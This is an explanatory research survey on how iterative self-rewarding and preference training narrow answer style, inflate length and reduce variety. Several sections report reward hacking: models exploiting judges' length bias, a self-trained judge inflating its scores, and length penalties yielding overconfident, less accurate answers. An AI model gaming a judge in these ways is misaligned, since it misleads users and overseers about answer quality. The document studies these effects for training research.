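A second experiment is more relevant to style. The reward was now the classifier's confidence in its top guess, whatever the class. But the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class shares grew steadily more uneven. In the same way, a judge that scores only clarity could make bullet points more common if it gives lists slightly higher scores. This is only an analogy, because the experiment used images. Yuan and colleagues also got no improvement from fine-tuning a language model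 only on its highest-scoring answers, so such training may have a weaker effect on text than it does in this theory.

### How ties break

According to the theory, a loop that gives two correct answers the same reward never removes either. Such ties are common when the reward is binary. In majority-vote training, for example, all the methods that reach the winning answer should keep their relative shares. If one disappears, something outside the ideal update must have removed it.

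One possible cause is chance. In practice, each round trains on a limited sample, so a style with a 50% share may make up 52% of the training examples in one round and 49% in the next. Each model starts from the previous model's share, so the share drifts randomly until it reaches 0% or 100%. This drift is the mechanism of model collapse, and it doesn't systematically favour any style.

Chance alone changes the share of a common style slowly. With 4,000 selected answers per round, about the number of pairs in the first self-rewarding round, the random error in a 50% share is around 0.8 percentage points, while the judge's 0.2 push moves the share by five points. Chance matters more for rare answers and for answers to a single prompt, where a round may contain only four samples. A method with a 5% share is missing from all four samples 81% of the time.

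Selection also makes short answers so rare that most sets leave them out by chance. Once 98% of answers are in the long style, 93% of four-answer sets contain no short answer. If developers corrected the judge at that point, it would have very few short answers to reward.

The optimiser is another candidate. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, looked at the path that training takes instead of its destination. They treat the choice of a final answer as a single draw from a softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities, and let gradient ascent raise the average reward. The ratio between two answers' probabilities then changes at the rate

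$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i\, a_i - p_j\, a_j$$

where the advantage a is an answer's reward minus the current average. If two answers have the same reward, they have the same advantage a, and the right-hand side is a(p_i − p_j). As long as a is positive, the more common answer pulls ahead, because the model produces it more often and so reinforces it more often.

Suppose a judge rewards two correct methods equally. The methods have shares of 40% and 30%, and wrong answers make up the rest. The average reward is 0.7 and both methods have an advantage of 0.3, but the gap between their shares starts to widen. When the formula is applied until only 1% of the answers are wrong, the leading method's share of the correct answers rises from 57% to nearly three-quarters.

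Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable under this objective even with equal rewards, but their equation supports a weaker claim. If every answer gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the ratios don't change. Wrong answers drive the effect, and it slows as they disappear. The equation also leaves out the KL penalty, which pulls the ratio between the two methods back towards the reference model's. The argument does establish that ties can break during training, and a loop that resets its reference after every round would lock in each partial shift.

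### Does the KL penalty protect variety?

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same formula. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by a positive number, so any answer the reference model could give keeps a nonzero probability. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues argue that under common settings the formula describes a collapsed model, so even perfect training would produce one.

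Both are right about the algebra. For two answers, the formula gives

$$\log \frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, a β of 0.001 makes the higher-scoring answer e¹⁰⁰ (about 2.7 × 10⁴³) times as likely as the other. GX-Chen and colleagues describe that β as commonly used. The other answer's probability stays above zero, but in practice it will never be sampled. Since mode collapse means that probability becomes concentrated, GX-Chen and colleagues have the stronger argument. A resetting loop produces the same ratio without a small β, because a hundred rounds at β = 0.1 are equivalent to one round at β = 0.001.

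When two answers have different rewards and different starting probabilities, which one wins depends on β. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, the more familiar of two good answers had a reward of 0.75 and the less familiar one had a reward of 1, with reference log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95. The two are equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. Above that value the familiar answer dominates, and below it the higher-scoring one does. In a loop with a resetting reference, each further round has the same effect as lowering β. At β = 0.5, the familiar answer would still lead after three rounds, and the other would overtake it in the fourth. Near that point the model produces both answers often, so a loop can look balanced for a few rounds while it is shifting from one dominant answer to the other.

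GX-Chen and colleagues also count equal rewards as a cause of collapse. If two correct answers have the same reward, their probabilities keep the reference model's ratio at every value of β, so an answer that starts 15 times less likely than the other stays 15 times less likely. This is a limitation for anyone who wants rare solutions, but training only preserves an imbalance that was already in the reference model.

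Such imbalances are often large, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the tokens of one 200-token answer are on average 5% less likely than those of another, the whole answer is more than 28,000 times less likely. A large enough imbalance can outweigh the judge's preferences, an outcome sometimes called preference collapse. Suppose the judge prefers answer A to answer B in 60% of comparisons, but A makes up only 1% of the cases in which the reference model writes either answer. One ideal round at β = 1 multiplies A's odds by 1.5, which raises its share to 1.5%.

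With a resetting reference, A reaches 57% after twelve rounds, 66% after thirteen and 97% after twenty. This kind of loop keeps moving towards the judge's favourite instead of settling at 60%, the share that would match the judge's preferences.

A competing explanation is that the form of the penalty is the cause. The usual KL penalty, called reverse KL, averages over the trained model's answers, whereas forward KL averages over the reference model's. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) calls reverse KL "mode-seeking" and argues that researchers have overlooked other divergences as a way to keep diversity.

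GX-Chen and colleagues argue that reverse KL's "mode-seeking" label comes from fitting simple curves. If someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks, the curve settles on one peak under reverse KL and stretches over both under forward KL. A language model is flexible enough to represent both peaks, so its optimum can keep both under either penalty. Forward KL gives a different formula for the optimum but also leaves the ratio between equally rewarded answers unchanged. The strength of the penalty and the size of the reward gaps seem to matter more than the direction of the KL.

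### Judges that change with the model

Everything so far assumes that the judge's preferences stay the same. In self-rewarding training, the model is its own judge, so each round changes those preferences at least slightly. If the model comes to favour the kind of answer it writes most often, even a judge that starts out indifferent can end up preferring one kind.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, analyse a loop of this type. Their judges are human users whose tastes drift towards what the model shows them, but the equations don't depend on who the judge is. Each output has a list of features, such as its tone or topic, and the judge has a list of weights for those features. The reward is the match between the two. After each round, the weights move a small step towards the average features of the model's new outputs:

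$$w_{t+1} = (1 - a)\, w_t + a\, \bar{\varphi}(p_{t+1})$$

Here w contains the judge's weights, φ̄ is the average of the features over the new model's outputs, and *a* is the adaptation rate. A further step keeps the weights from growing too large. The model is updated by selecting winners in the same way as in Ferbach and colleagues' loop.

An invented example with two unrelated styles shows the added effect of drift in the judge's preference. The long style starts with 52% of the answers, and the judge starts with no preference. Each round, the judge's preference for the long style keeps 90% of its old value and gains 10% of the long style's share minus the short style's. The log-odds of the long style then rise by the size of that preference. The long style's share grows slowly at first, reaching 57% after ten rounds, then 84% after twenty and 97% after twenty-five. With a fixed judge,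 it would have stayed at 52%. The initial lead decided the outcome here, so the short style would have won if it had started at 52%.

Wei and colleagues prove that, without outside data, any single output can be a resting point of such a system, where the model produces only that output and the judge's preferences match it. They call the approach to such a point "winner lock-in". Their theorem requires the judge's preferences to be close to the winner's features already, and the winner must start with more than 75% of the outputs even in the most favourable case. The theorem therefore shows that a near-collapse completes itself, but it doesn't support the broader claim in their introduction that any item with a slight advantage will lock in.

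Outputs with identical features are also an exception. A judge can't tell them apart, so it doesn't come to favour one over the other. For language models, a drifting judge might therefore leave alone any variety it doesn't notice. A judge that responds to layout but not to the line of argument could standardise layout and leave the arguments as varied as they were.

The experiments are less informative about preference drift than they seem. Wei and colleagues also used CIFAR-10, generating 10,000 images and selecting 5,000 in each round. With a judge that initially favoured aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in twenty rounds, and with a judge that favoured cats, cats came to dominate. But the judge adapted by only 1% per round, so most of its initial preference remained at the end. A fixed judge with the same strong preference would have produced nearly the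 same result. Wei and colleagues did try other adaptation rates, which mainly changed how fast the preferences drifted and did not remove the lock-in.

A judge can also go wrong without adopting the model's tastes. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, study a separate reward model that developers retrain on the current model's answers. Retraining is meant to correct the reward model's mistakes, but the reward model then learns mostly from the kinds of answer that the current model writes most, which are often the ones the reward model overrates. Standard training ignores the current model's influence on the future reward model, and Gauthier and colleagues show that the two models can then reinforce each other's errors.

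In their small simulations, the reward model learned from the true value of each answer, but the failure was still likely if the reward model was too simple to represent that value. A model that judges its own answers doesn't have those true values to learn from.

None of these papers measures how quickly real self-judges drift towards their own style. Yuan and colleagues' judge agreed with human rankings slightly more often after training than before, so training doesn't always make a judge worse. However, a 50.5% preference for one layout would be hard to detect from agreement on ordinary pairs.

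### Where real training departs from the theory

The formula assumes that every round reaches its optimum. In practice, DPO trains on a few thousand pairs and ends when a development score stops improving, so the change is usually smaller than exp(r/β).

The way developers build preference pairs can greatly amplify a judge's bias. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge with a slight preference picks its favourite only slightly more than half the time. In the self-rewarding loop, however, the chosen answer is the one with the highest average score. If the judge adds a tenth of a point to every long answer, then the longer of two otherwise equal answers wins every time. Trained on such pairs alone, DPO would keep widening the implied reward gap without limit, and the shift would stop only when training ended. A small but consistent bias is therefore more dangerous here than a larger, intermittent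 one, although it changes the outcome only when the answers' scores are otherwise close.

The KL penalty is often weaker than the theory assumes. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, teaching material on reinforcement learning from human feedback, early systems adjusted the penalty's weight, β, during training to keep the model at a set distance from its reference. Current systems mostly use a small constant value, and many recipes for training reasoning models have no KL term. Without that term, the optimum contains only top-scoring answers from the first round on, and the remaining variety depends on when training stops.

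Published loops also tend to be short. The original self-rewarding experiment had two rounds of DPO, over which the example's bias of 0.2 per round would raise the long style's share only from 50% to 60%. If a style changes visibly in two or three rounds, either the bias per round must be well above 0.2 or something other than the judge's preference must be contributing.

The two-style example also gives every long answer the same reward. Real scores vary within a style, and the style's share grows in proportion to the average of exp(r/β) over its answers. Because the exponential gives extra weight to high scores, a style with a few outstanding answers can displace a more even one with the same mean score. Those few answers also come to dominate within the style, so the output keeps narrowing after one style has displaced the others.

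The formula treats each prompt separately, which is perhaps its largest departure from real training. Under the formula, a preference for headings in answers about percentages has no effect on answers about grief. But a neural network uses the same weights for both, so training that makes headings more likely on some prompts can make them more likely on others, including prompts where no judge rewarded them. That would help explain how narrowing on individual prompts leads to a single style across prompts, but the theory can't predict how far a preference will spread.

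## Why do answers get longer, and does controlling length help?

Length is the easiest part of style to measure, and in self-judged training it can change a lot in two rounds. In the original self-rewarding experiment, the model's answers got longer each round and its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose, while its scores on several tests with fixed answers fell slightly.

| Model | Average answer, characters | Win rate | School maths (GSM8K) | Factual questions (Natural Questions) |
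| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M1 | 1,092 | 9.94% | 60.3% | 35.5% |
| M2 | 1,552 | 15.38% | 59.3% | 33.1% |
| M3 | 2,552 | 20.44% | 57.7% | 31.9% |

Yuan and colleagues cautioned that length may have contributed to the gains. They also left open whether their training loop allows reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without improving its answers.

The researchers did check the automatic judge against people. For 50 prompts, they compared each model's answer with one from a baseline fine-tuned only on the human-written seed answers. Three of the researchers judged every pair without knowing which model had written which answer, and the majority decided. The lead over the baseline grew from M1 to M3, as it had with GPT-4 as the judge, so the gains probably didn't come from a quirk of GPT-4. But people also tend to favour longer answers, so the check can't rule out a bias towards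 length that humans and GPT-4 share.

Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, stayed at about 69%, and the win rate barely improved on mathematics and logic prompts. This suggests that later models weren't winning by being right more often. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the training mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had.

### How the longer answer wins a pair

Length bias is a judge's tendency to score longer answers higher at equal quality. It has the most influence when nothing else separates the answers, as on a prompt that the model already handles well:

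1. All four sampled answers are correct, so correctness can't decide between them.
2. The judge gives them nearly the same score. In the judging examples that Yuan and colleagues prepared, fours were so common that they threw some of them out.
3. A small length bias can then decide which answer gets the highest average and becomes the chosen one.

The scoring prompt does little to prevent this. Its fourth point requires a comprehensive answer but allows "slight room for improvement in clarity, conciseness or focus". Only the fifth point rules out extraneous information.

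Suppose a judge gives every correct answer a four or a five. It gives short answers a five 10% of the time and long ones a five 20% of the time, so their average scores are 4.1 and 4.2. The loop scores one short and one long answer three times each, and drops the pair if their averages tie, which happens 47% of the time. The long answer wins in 38% of cases and the short one in 15%, so the long answer is chosen in 72% of the remaining pairs. Averaging more scores increases this share, because it reduces the noise but not the judge's bias towards long answers. With eleven scores per answer, the long one wins 80% of the remaining pairs. DPO then treats these narrow wins the same as large ones, because it ignores the size of the score gap.

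The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls exploiting writing style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models as judges and found that most favoured longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. When the shorter answer was a truncated version of the longer one, all five picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so preferring the longer answer is not always a bias.

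Separate reward models differ as well. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether five of them could choose correct solutions to school mathematics problems over incorrect ones. One, based on the small DeBERTa model, was right 84% of the time when the correct solution was verbose and 50% when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise. One of these was right 81% of the time when it was concise and 56% when it was verbose. A loop that used one of those four on mathematics might shorten answers.

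### DPO's own contribution

The judge is only one source of extra length. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on two sets of human preferences, one for dialogue and one for summaries. The chosen answers averaged only 5% longer than the rejected ones for dialogue and 8% longer for summaries. Yet the trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and a smaller β made them longer still.

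Park and colleagues traced this to the implicit reward, the quantity β·g that DPO fits in place of a separate reward model. The implicit reward had little or no relation to length on the answers in the training data, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the trained model's own answers. The model had learned from the pairs which answers were better within a narrow range of lengths, and outside that range the implicit reward largely tracked length. For this reason, DICE, a loop that uses the implicit reward to judge answers, corrects the reward for length.

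Length also affects DPO directly, because g is a sum over tokens. Raising every token's probability by 1% adds about 3 to g for a 300-token answer but only about 1 for a 100-token answer. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that DPO's optimisation is sensitive to length and offers a modified version that shortened outputs by 10% to 40%.

Ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so these effects act once. If training repeats in a loop on newly generated pairs, they can compound along with the judge's bias.

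### Correcting a win rate for length

If the evaluator also has a length bias, a rising win rate can't show whether a loop has improved anything else. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore estimate what a model's win rate would have been if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 prompts on which a GPT-4 model compares each answer with a baseline answer, and it is the source of the win rates in the table above. The correction fits a regression to those verdicts:

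$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\big(\Delta\ell / s\big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

The θ terms are the general strengths of the model and the baseline. In the middle term, Δℓ is the difference in length between the two answers, *s* is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how much length affects the verdict. The tanh function flattens out, so each further increase in length matters less. The last term accounts for prompts that are unusually hard or easy for the baseline. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted wins over all prompts.

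Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline, φ is 1, and the model's answers are always one standard deviation longer. The length term is then tanh(1), or 0.76, and the raw win rate is 68%. The length-controlled win rate is 50%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling GPT-4 Turbo to be either concise or as detailed as possible, and comparing the results with its own standard answers. The raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, and the corrected one from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, the correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. The increase fell just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.07).

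The correction is incomplete. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) varied one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% just by asking for longer or shorter answers. The regression also doesn't distinguish filler from useful detail, so it gives too little credit to a model whose longer answers are better. And it doesn't correct for a preference for headings or lists, except where they correlate with length.

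### Meta-Rewarding and the choice of shorter winners

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a follow-up to the self-rewarding experiment, tried to stop answers from getting longer by changing how the loop picks its preference pairs. The experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an already instruction-tuned model, and ran four rounds of DPO with 5,000 prompts each. The model wrote seven answers to every prompt and scored each answer eleven times, using the same scoring prompt as Yuan and colleagues.

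The new rule treats answers with similar scores as equally good. It takes the highest and lowest average scores for the prompt, S_max and S_min, and uses a parameter ρ between 0 and 1 to define a top tier and a bottom tier:

$$\text{top: } S \ge (1-\rho)\,S_{\max} + \rho\, S_{\min} \qquad\quad \text{bottom: } S \le (1-\rho)\,S_{\min} + \rho\, S_{\max}$$

The shortest answer in the top tier becomes the chosen one, and the longest in the bottom tier becomes the rejected one. Here is an invented prompt with seven scored answers:

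| Answer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Characters | 2,900 | 2,300 | 1,500 | 1,900 | 2,600 | 1,700 | 1,100 |

The scores span one point, so each tier is ρ points deep:

| ρ | Top tier | Bottom tier | Chosen | Rejected | Difference in length | Difference in score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
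| 0 | A | G | A | G | +1,800 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | A, B | G | B | G | +1,200 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | A, B, C | F, G | C | F | −200 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | A, B, C, D | E, F, G | C | E | −1,100 | 0.4 |

The pair trains the model to write longer answers when ρ is 0 and shorter ones when ρ is 0.4. But at 0.4 the two answers also differ less in score, so the pair is a weaker signal of quality. Above 0.5 the tiers overlap, and the chosen answer can score lower than the rejected one. At 1, the scores have no effect, and the shortest answer is always chosen over the longest.

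The paper varied ρ in the fourth round, both for its own method and for a self-rewarding loop without the extra judge training:

| Loop | ρ in round four | Average characters | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-rewarding | 0 | 2,063 | 36.1% | 34.7% |
| Self-rewarding | 0.1 | 2,005 | 35.4% | 35.5% |
| Self-rewarding | 0.3 | 1,806 | 32.0% | 35.8% |
| Meta-Rewarding | 0 | 2,212 | – | – |
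| Meta-Rewarding | 0.3 | 2,127 | – | – |
| Meta-Rewarding | 0.35 | 2,067 | – | – |
| Meta-Rewarding | 0.4 | 2,003 | 39.5% | 39.4% |

In the self-rewarding loop, a larger ρ lowered the raw win rate by about four points and raised the length-corrected win rate by about one. Discarding pairs whose chosen answer exceeded 2,500 characters did worse on both measures.

Over the four rounds of Meta-Rewarding, average length stayed between 1,949 and 2,064 characters while the length-controlled win rate rose from 27.9% to 39.4%. This is good evidence that self-judging can raise the win rate without lengthening answers, but it doesn't show that ρ held the length down. Answers in the self-rewarding comparison also stayed between 1,940 and 1,983 characters, even though ρ was 0 for the first three rounds and chosen answers were limited to 2,500 characters only in the first. The starting model may explain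 the difference from the original experiment. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already wrote about 1,900 characters, close to the length of GPT-4 Turbo's answers on this benchmark, whereas M1 started at 1,092.

Meta-Rewarding needed the rule more than the simpler self-rewarding loop did. The researchers raised ρ from 0 in the first round to 0.32 in the second and third and 0.4 in the fourth. At a ρ of 0.3, Meta-Rewarding's answers got longer in the fourth round, while the self-rewarding loop's got shorter. This may be because Meta-Rewarding had also trained its judge, and the trained judge favoured length more strongly, but the paper doesn't measure this.

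### How the trained judge drifted

Meta-Rewarding is named for the model's third role, which is to judge its own verdicts. For each prompt, the method uses the answer whose eleven scores varied most. The model, as meta-judge, compares the verdicts on that answer two at a time, in both orders. Each verdict gets an Elo rating based on its wins, and the highest-rated and lowest-rated verdicts form a preference pair. DPO on these pairs trains the model to judge.

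The meta-judge had biases of its own. It favoured longer verdicts, so the researchers dropped pairs in which the chosen verdict was too long. When two verdicts gave different scores, it picked the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. When the scores were equal, it picked whichever verdict came first 48% of the time in the first round and 88% in the second.

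If the higher score nearly always wins, DPO teaches the judge to give higher scores regardless of the answer. After two rounds of this, the judge's mean score had risen from 4.1 to above 4.7. Better answers can't explain the rise, because the judge scored answers from the same original Llama model each time. The judge had also started to use scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although the prompt asks for whole points, and this kept some distinctions between good answers. But a mean above 4.7 leaves little room on a five-point scale, and when scores bunch near the top, length can again decide the pair.

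The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 63.2% before the loop to 66.6% after the second round, then fell to 63.0% by the fourth. This may be because the model's answers had become less like the human-written ones in the test.

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) deals with bunched scores in another way. It takes the rejected answers from the original model and the chosen ones from a model trained one step ahead, which keeps a clear gap in quality between them. This makes ties less common but doesn't control length. If later models write longer answers, the chosen answer will usually be the longer one, and training on these pairs will favour length more consistently than before.

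### Penalising length in the loss

Instead of changing how the loop picks pairs, developers can put a cost on length into the training objective. Park and colleagues subtract α times the number of tokens, |y|, from the reward. The best possible model then gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp((r − α|y|)/β). The same derivation as for ordinary DPO then gives

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,[g(y_w) - g(y_l)] + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\Big)\Big]$$

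The last term has the correct sign even though it lowers the loss when the chosen answer is longer, because a pair with a low loss has little influence on the update. A win by a longer answer therefore counts as weak evidence of quality. Suppose α is 0.02 and training has just started, so both values of g are 0. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the verdict already has a probability of 88% under the loss, so the pair changes the model little. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the probability is 12% and the pair has over seven times the influence.

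On the dialogue data, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of the model's answers within the first tenth of a pass through the data, and the win rate peaked at the same point. With the penalty, length hardly changed, and the win rate kept rising for two passes and ended higher than with ordinary DPO. Park and colleagues suggest that a model trained without the penalty first learns to write longer answers and then fails to learn subtler qualities. They tested only one size of model.

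In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used this loss in a loop. They started from OpenChat 3.5, a seven-billion-parameter model, and used each round's model as the reference for the next. A fixed external reward model, Starling-RM-34B, ranked the answers in each pair, so the model being trained didn't judge its own answers. They applied no penalty in the first round, because answers were still shorter than those of the leading models, and set α to 0.02 in later rounds.

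| Model | Average characters | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 1,376 | 12.4% | 17.7% |
| Round 1 | 2,058 | 30.5% | 29.4% |
| Round 2, with penalty | 1,938 | 41.7% | 42.1% |
| Round 3, with penalty | 2,045 | 50.3% | 50.5% |
| Round 3, no penalty throughout | about 5,600 | 57.6% | 45.5% |

Without the penalty, the loop had a higher raw win rate but a lower corrected one. The paper's text gives the corrected rate as 12%, but its results table gives 45.5%. The two rates in the table are 12 points apart, so the 12% is probably that gap. Long answers from such a loop aren't always correct. One of the loop's sample answers, to a question about why the moon is visible by day, lists six reasons, including lunar eclipses and equinoxes, and says that a full moon is almost as luminous as the sun.

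Even with the length penalty, accuracy on school mathematics still fell from 72% for the starting model to 66% after the third round. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the penalised loop scored 20.7% and the unpenalised one 18.1%, but a single round of ordinary DPO did better than both, at 22.1%.

When the reference resets each round, a length penalty compounds in the same way as a bias. If the judge adds *b* to the reward for every extra token and the penalty subtracts α, the pull towards length over T ideal rounds is T(b − α)/β per token. Answers keep growing if α is slightly too small and keep shrinking if it is slightly too large, so a single fixed value is unlikely to hold length steady over many rounds. Liu and colleagues instead switched their penalty on after the first round, and Meta-Rewarding raised ρ over successive rounds.

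### Length control in reinforcement learning

Most recent experiments on length control use reinforcement learning with an external reward, so they are only indirect evidence about self-judging loops, but they show that the problem persists in newer models. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) reports that, without a length penalty, a reasoning model's final answers grew rapidly while its reasoning stayed about the same length. With the penalty, both grew moderately.

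Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, using a learned reward model to score its answers. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On Arena-Hard, average length doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, and the score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. With a smaller model, the same training raised the Arena-Hard score from 66.6 to 85.8 but lowered the AlpacaEval score from 40.1 to 33.9.

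Li and colleagues argue that the usual penalty, which subtracts a cost for length from the reward, creates a shortcut. If every answer in a group is equally bad, the only remaining difference is length, and the model can raise its reward by writing less. In their tests, this kind of penalty led to rapid shortening and worse performance at every strength they tried. They multiply the reward instead:

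$$\hat{R} = R \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\, \ell / \bar{\ell}}$$

Here ℓ is the answer's length and ℓ̄ is the group's average length. With α at 0.33, the paper's value, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. An answer with no reward gains nothing from being short. The method held Qwen3-8B's answers to 1,178 tokens on Arena-Hard and scored 92.8, higher than the unpenalised run.

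A length penalty can also apply only under certain conditions. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), which trains a model to judge computer code, penalises an unusually long attempt only if it has earned at least 90% of the full reward and at least a quarter of its group share the top reward. Failed attempts and rare successes on hard problems are therefore not penalised. When the researchers kept a penalty on all the time, the median attempt fell from 17,200 to 12,900 tokens, the model took fewer steps to check the code, and one measure of its success fell from 62.3% to 59.1%.

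All of these controls also affect variety. When two answers are equally good, the control picks the shorter one, where a biased judge would have picked the longer. If the control is too strong, a loop could converge on short answers instead of long ones. Most of these experiments report only average lengths, which don't show whether style has become more uniform. An average of 2,000 characters could come from answers of many different lengths or from answers that are all nearly the same length.

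### The preferences that remain

A length penalty removes one way of raising the score, and training may then rely more on the others. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a learned reward model, and subtracted a cost for each token. They ran three strengths of penalty, including none, four times each:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
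| --- | --- | --- |
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

The model became more confident while giving fewer correct answers, and its stated confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so someone who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have thought the penalty worked. Runs without a penalty kept the original model's confidence and accuracy, which suggests the penalty caused the changes. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that penalising length discourages hedging, and that reward models score the lack of hedging as confidence. They used the subtractive kind of penalty that Li and colleagues criticise, and a multiplicative one might do less harm.

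Other biases could interact with length in the same way. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers that eight models gave to people describing a conflict. Reddit users had judged each of these people to be at fault. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. A length penalty could therefore encourage flattery, although the penalised training runs showed no significant increase in it.

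Even the length bias can survive a correction. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method for removing length from reward scores. Across a whole set of prompts, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But when they compared answers to the same prompt, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of those the new bias was stronger than the old one. Self-judging loops also compare answers to the same prompt, so a correction that works across prompts could still bias every pair. They also surveyed 30 published bias corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it removed one bias without strengthening another.

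### When longer answers help, and when loops shorten them

Some of the added length is useful. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three small models on mathematics, and one of them also on programming, with several kinds and strengths of length control. In many settings, accuracy rose with average length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, the best version of one model scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version without a length penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000.

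Performance declined on long answers because individual attempts strayed more often from the model's most common result for a problem, even though that result was correct more often as answers grew. The best answer length might therefore be longer for a loop that trains on a majority vote than for a user who reads only one answer. These tasks have checkable results, but the best length for advice or an essay is harder to establish because the usual evaluator is a judge with a length bias.

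Some loops that train on majority votes shorten their answers, while scoring with rubrics can lengthen answers even when no criterion mentions length. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) uses a reward that depends less directly on a judge's taste. A model reads an answer and tries to reconstruct the instruction behind it, and the reward is higher when the reconstruction is closer to the original. Off-topic padding makes the reconstruction worse, so it lowers the reward. In the paper's experiments, answers did not get longer during training with this reward, although performance improved on all the benchmarks. Those benchmarks all have checkable answers, so it remains unclear whether the reward would also resist on-topic padding.

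## What happens to variety over several rounds of training?

Researchers who measured variety after each round of self-training have found that it falls, as the theory predicts. But models in later rounds have also had more training, and even a single pass of training on another model's answers can remove a lot of variety. The decline alone therefore doesn't show that the self-training loop is the cause.

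### Accuracy rises while solutions become more alike

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B over several rounds on common-sense questions, school mathematics, competition mathematics and short programming tasks. In the first round, each model imitated the solutions that came with the data. In each later round, the model wrote 50 answers to every training problem, and the researchers marked each answer right or wrong against the known solution. They then trained the model to imitate its correct answers, ran DPO on pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, or alternated between the two methods.

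*R-Diverse* (2026) found that in R-Zero, where the model writes the questions as well as answering them, new questions increasingly repeated those from earlier rounds.

Accuracy rose under all three methods and levelled off after four or five rounds. The table gives Mistral 7B's accuracy on test problems after the first round and in the best later round:

| Task | Round 1 | Imitation | DPO | Alternating |
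| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 73.4% | 77.8% | 79.9% | 79.6% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 61.8% | 68.9% | 71.0% | 72.8% |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 11.6% | 15.4% | 15.3% | 17.6% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 35.2% | 35.8% | 37.0% | 36.4% |

The smallest programming gain, three problems out of 500, is less convincing than the others because picking the best round by its test score could produce a gain that small by luck.

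Over the same rounds, Mistral's answers became more alike in wording, in meaning and, for mathematics, in the equations they used. Wu and colleagues measured correct and incorrect answers separately and found that variety fell in both groups, so the removal of errors does not fully explain the loss of variety. DPO kept slightly more variety in meaning than imitation did.

This happened even though style did not affect the marking. All correct answers to a problem earned the same reward, so an ideal update would have preserved their relative shares. Chance and the optimiser can both shift these shares, and the sampling settings may also have contributed.

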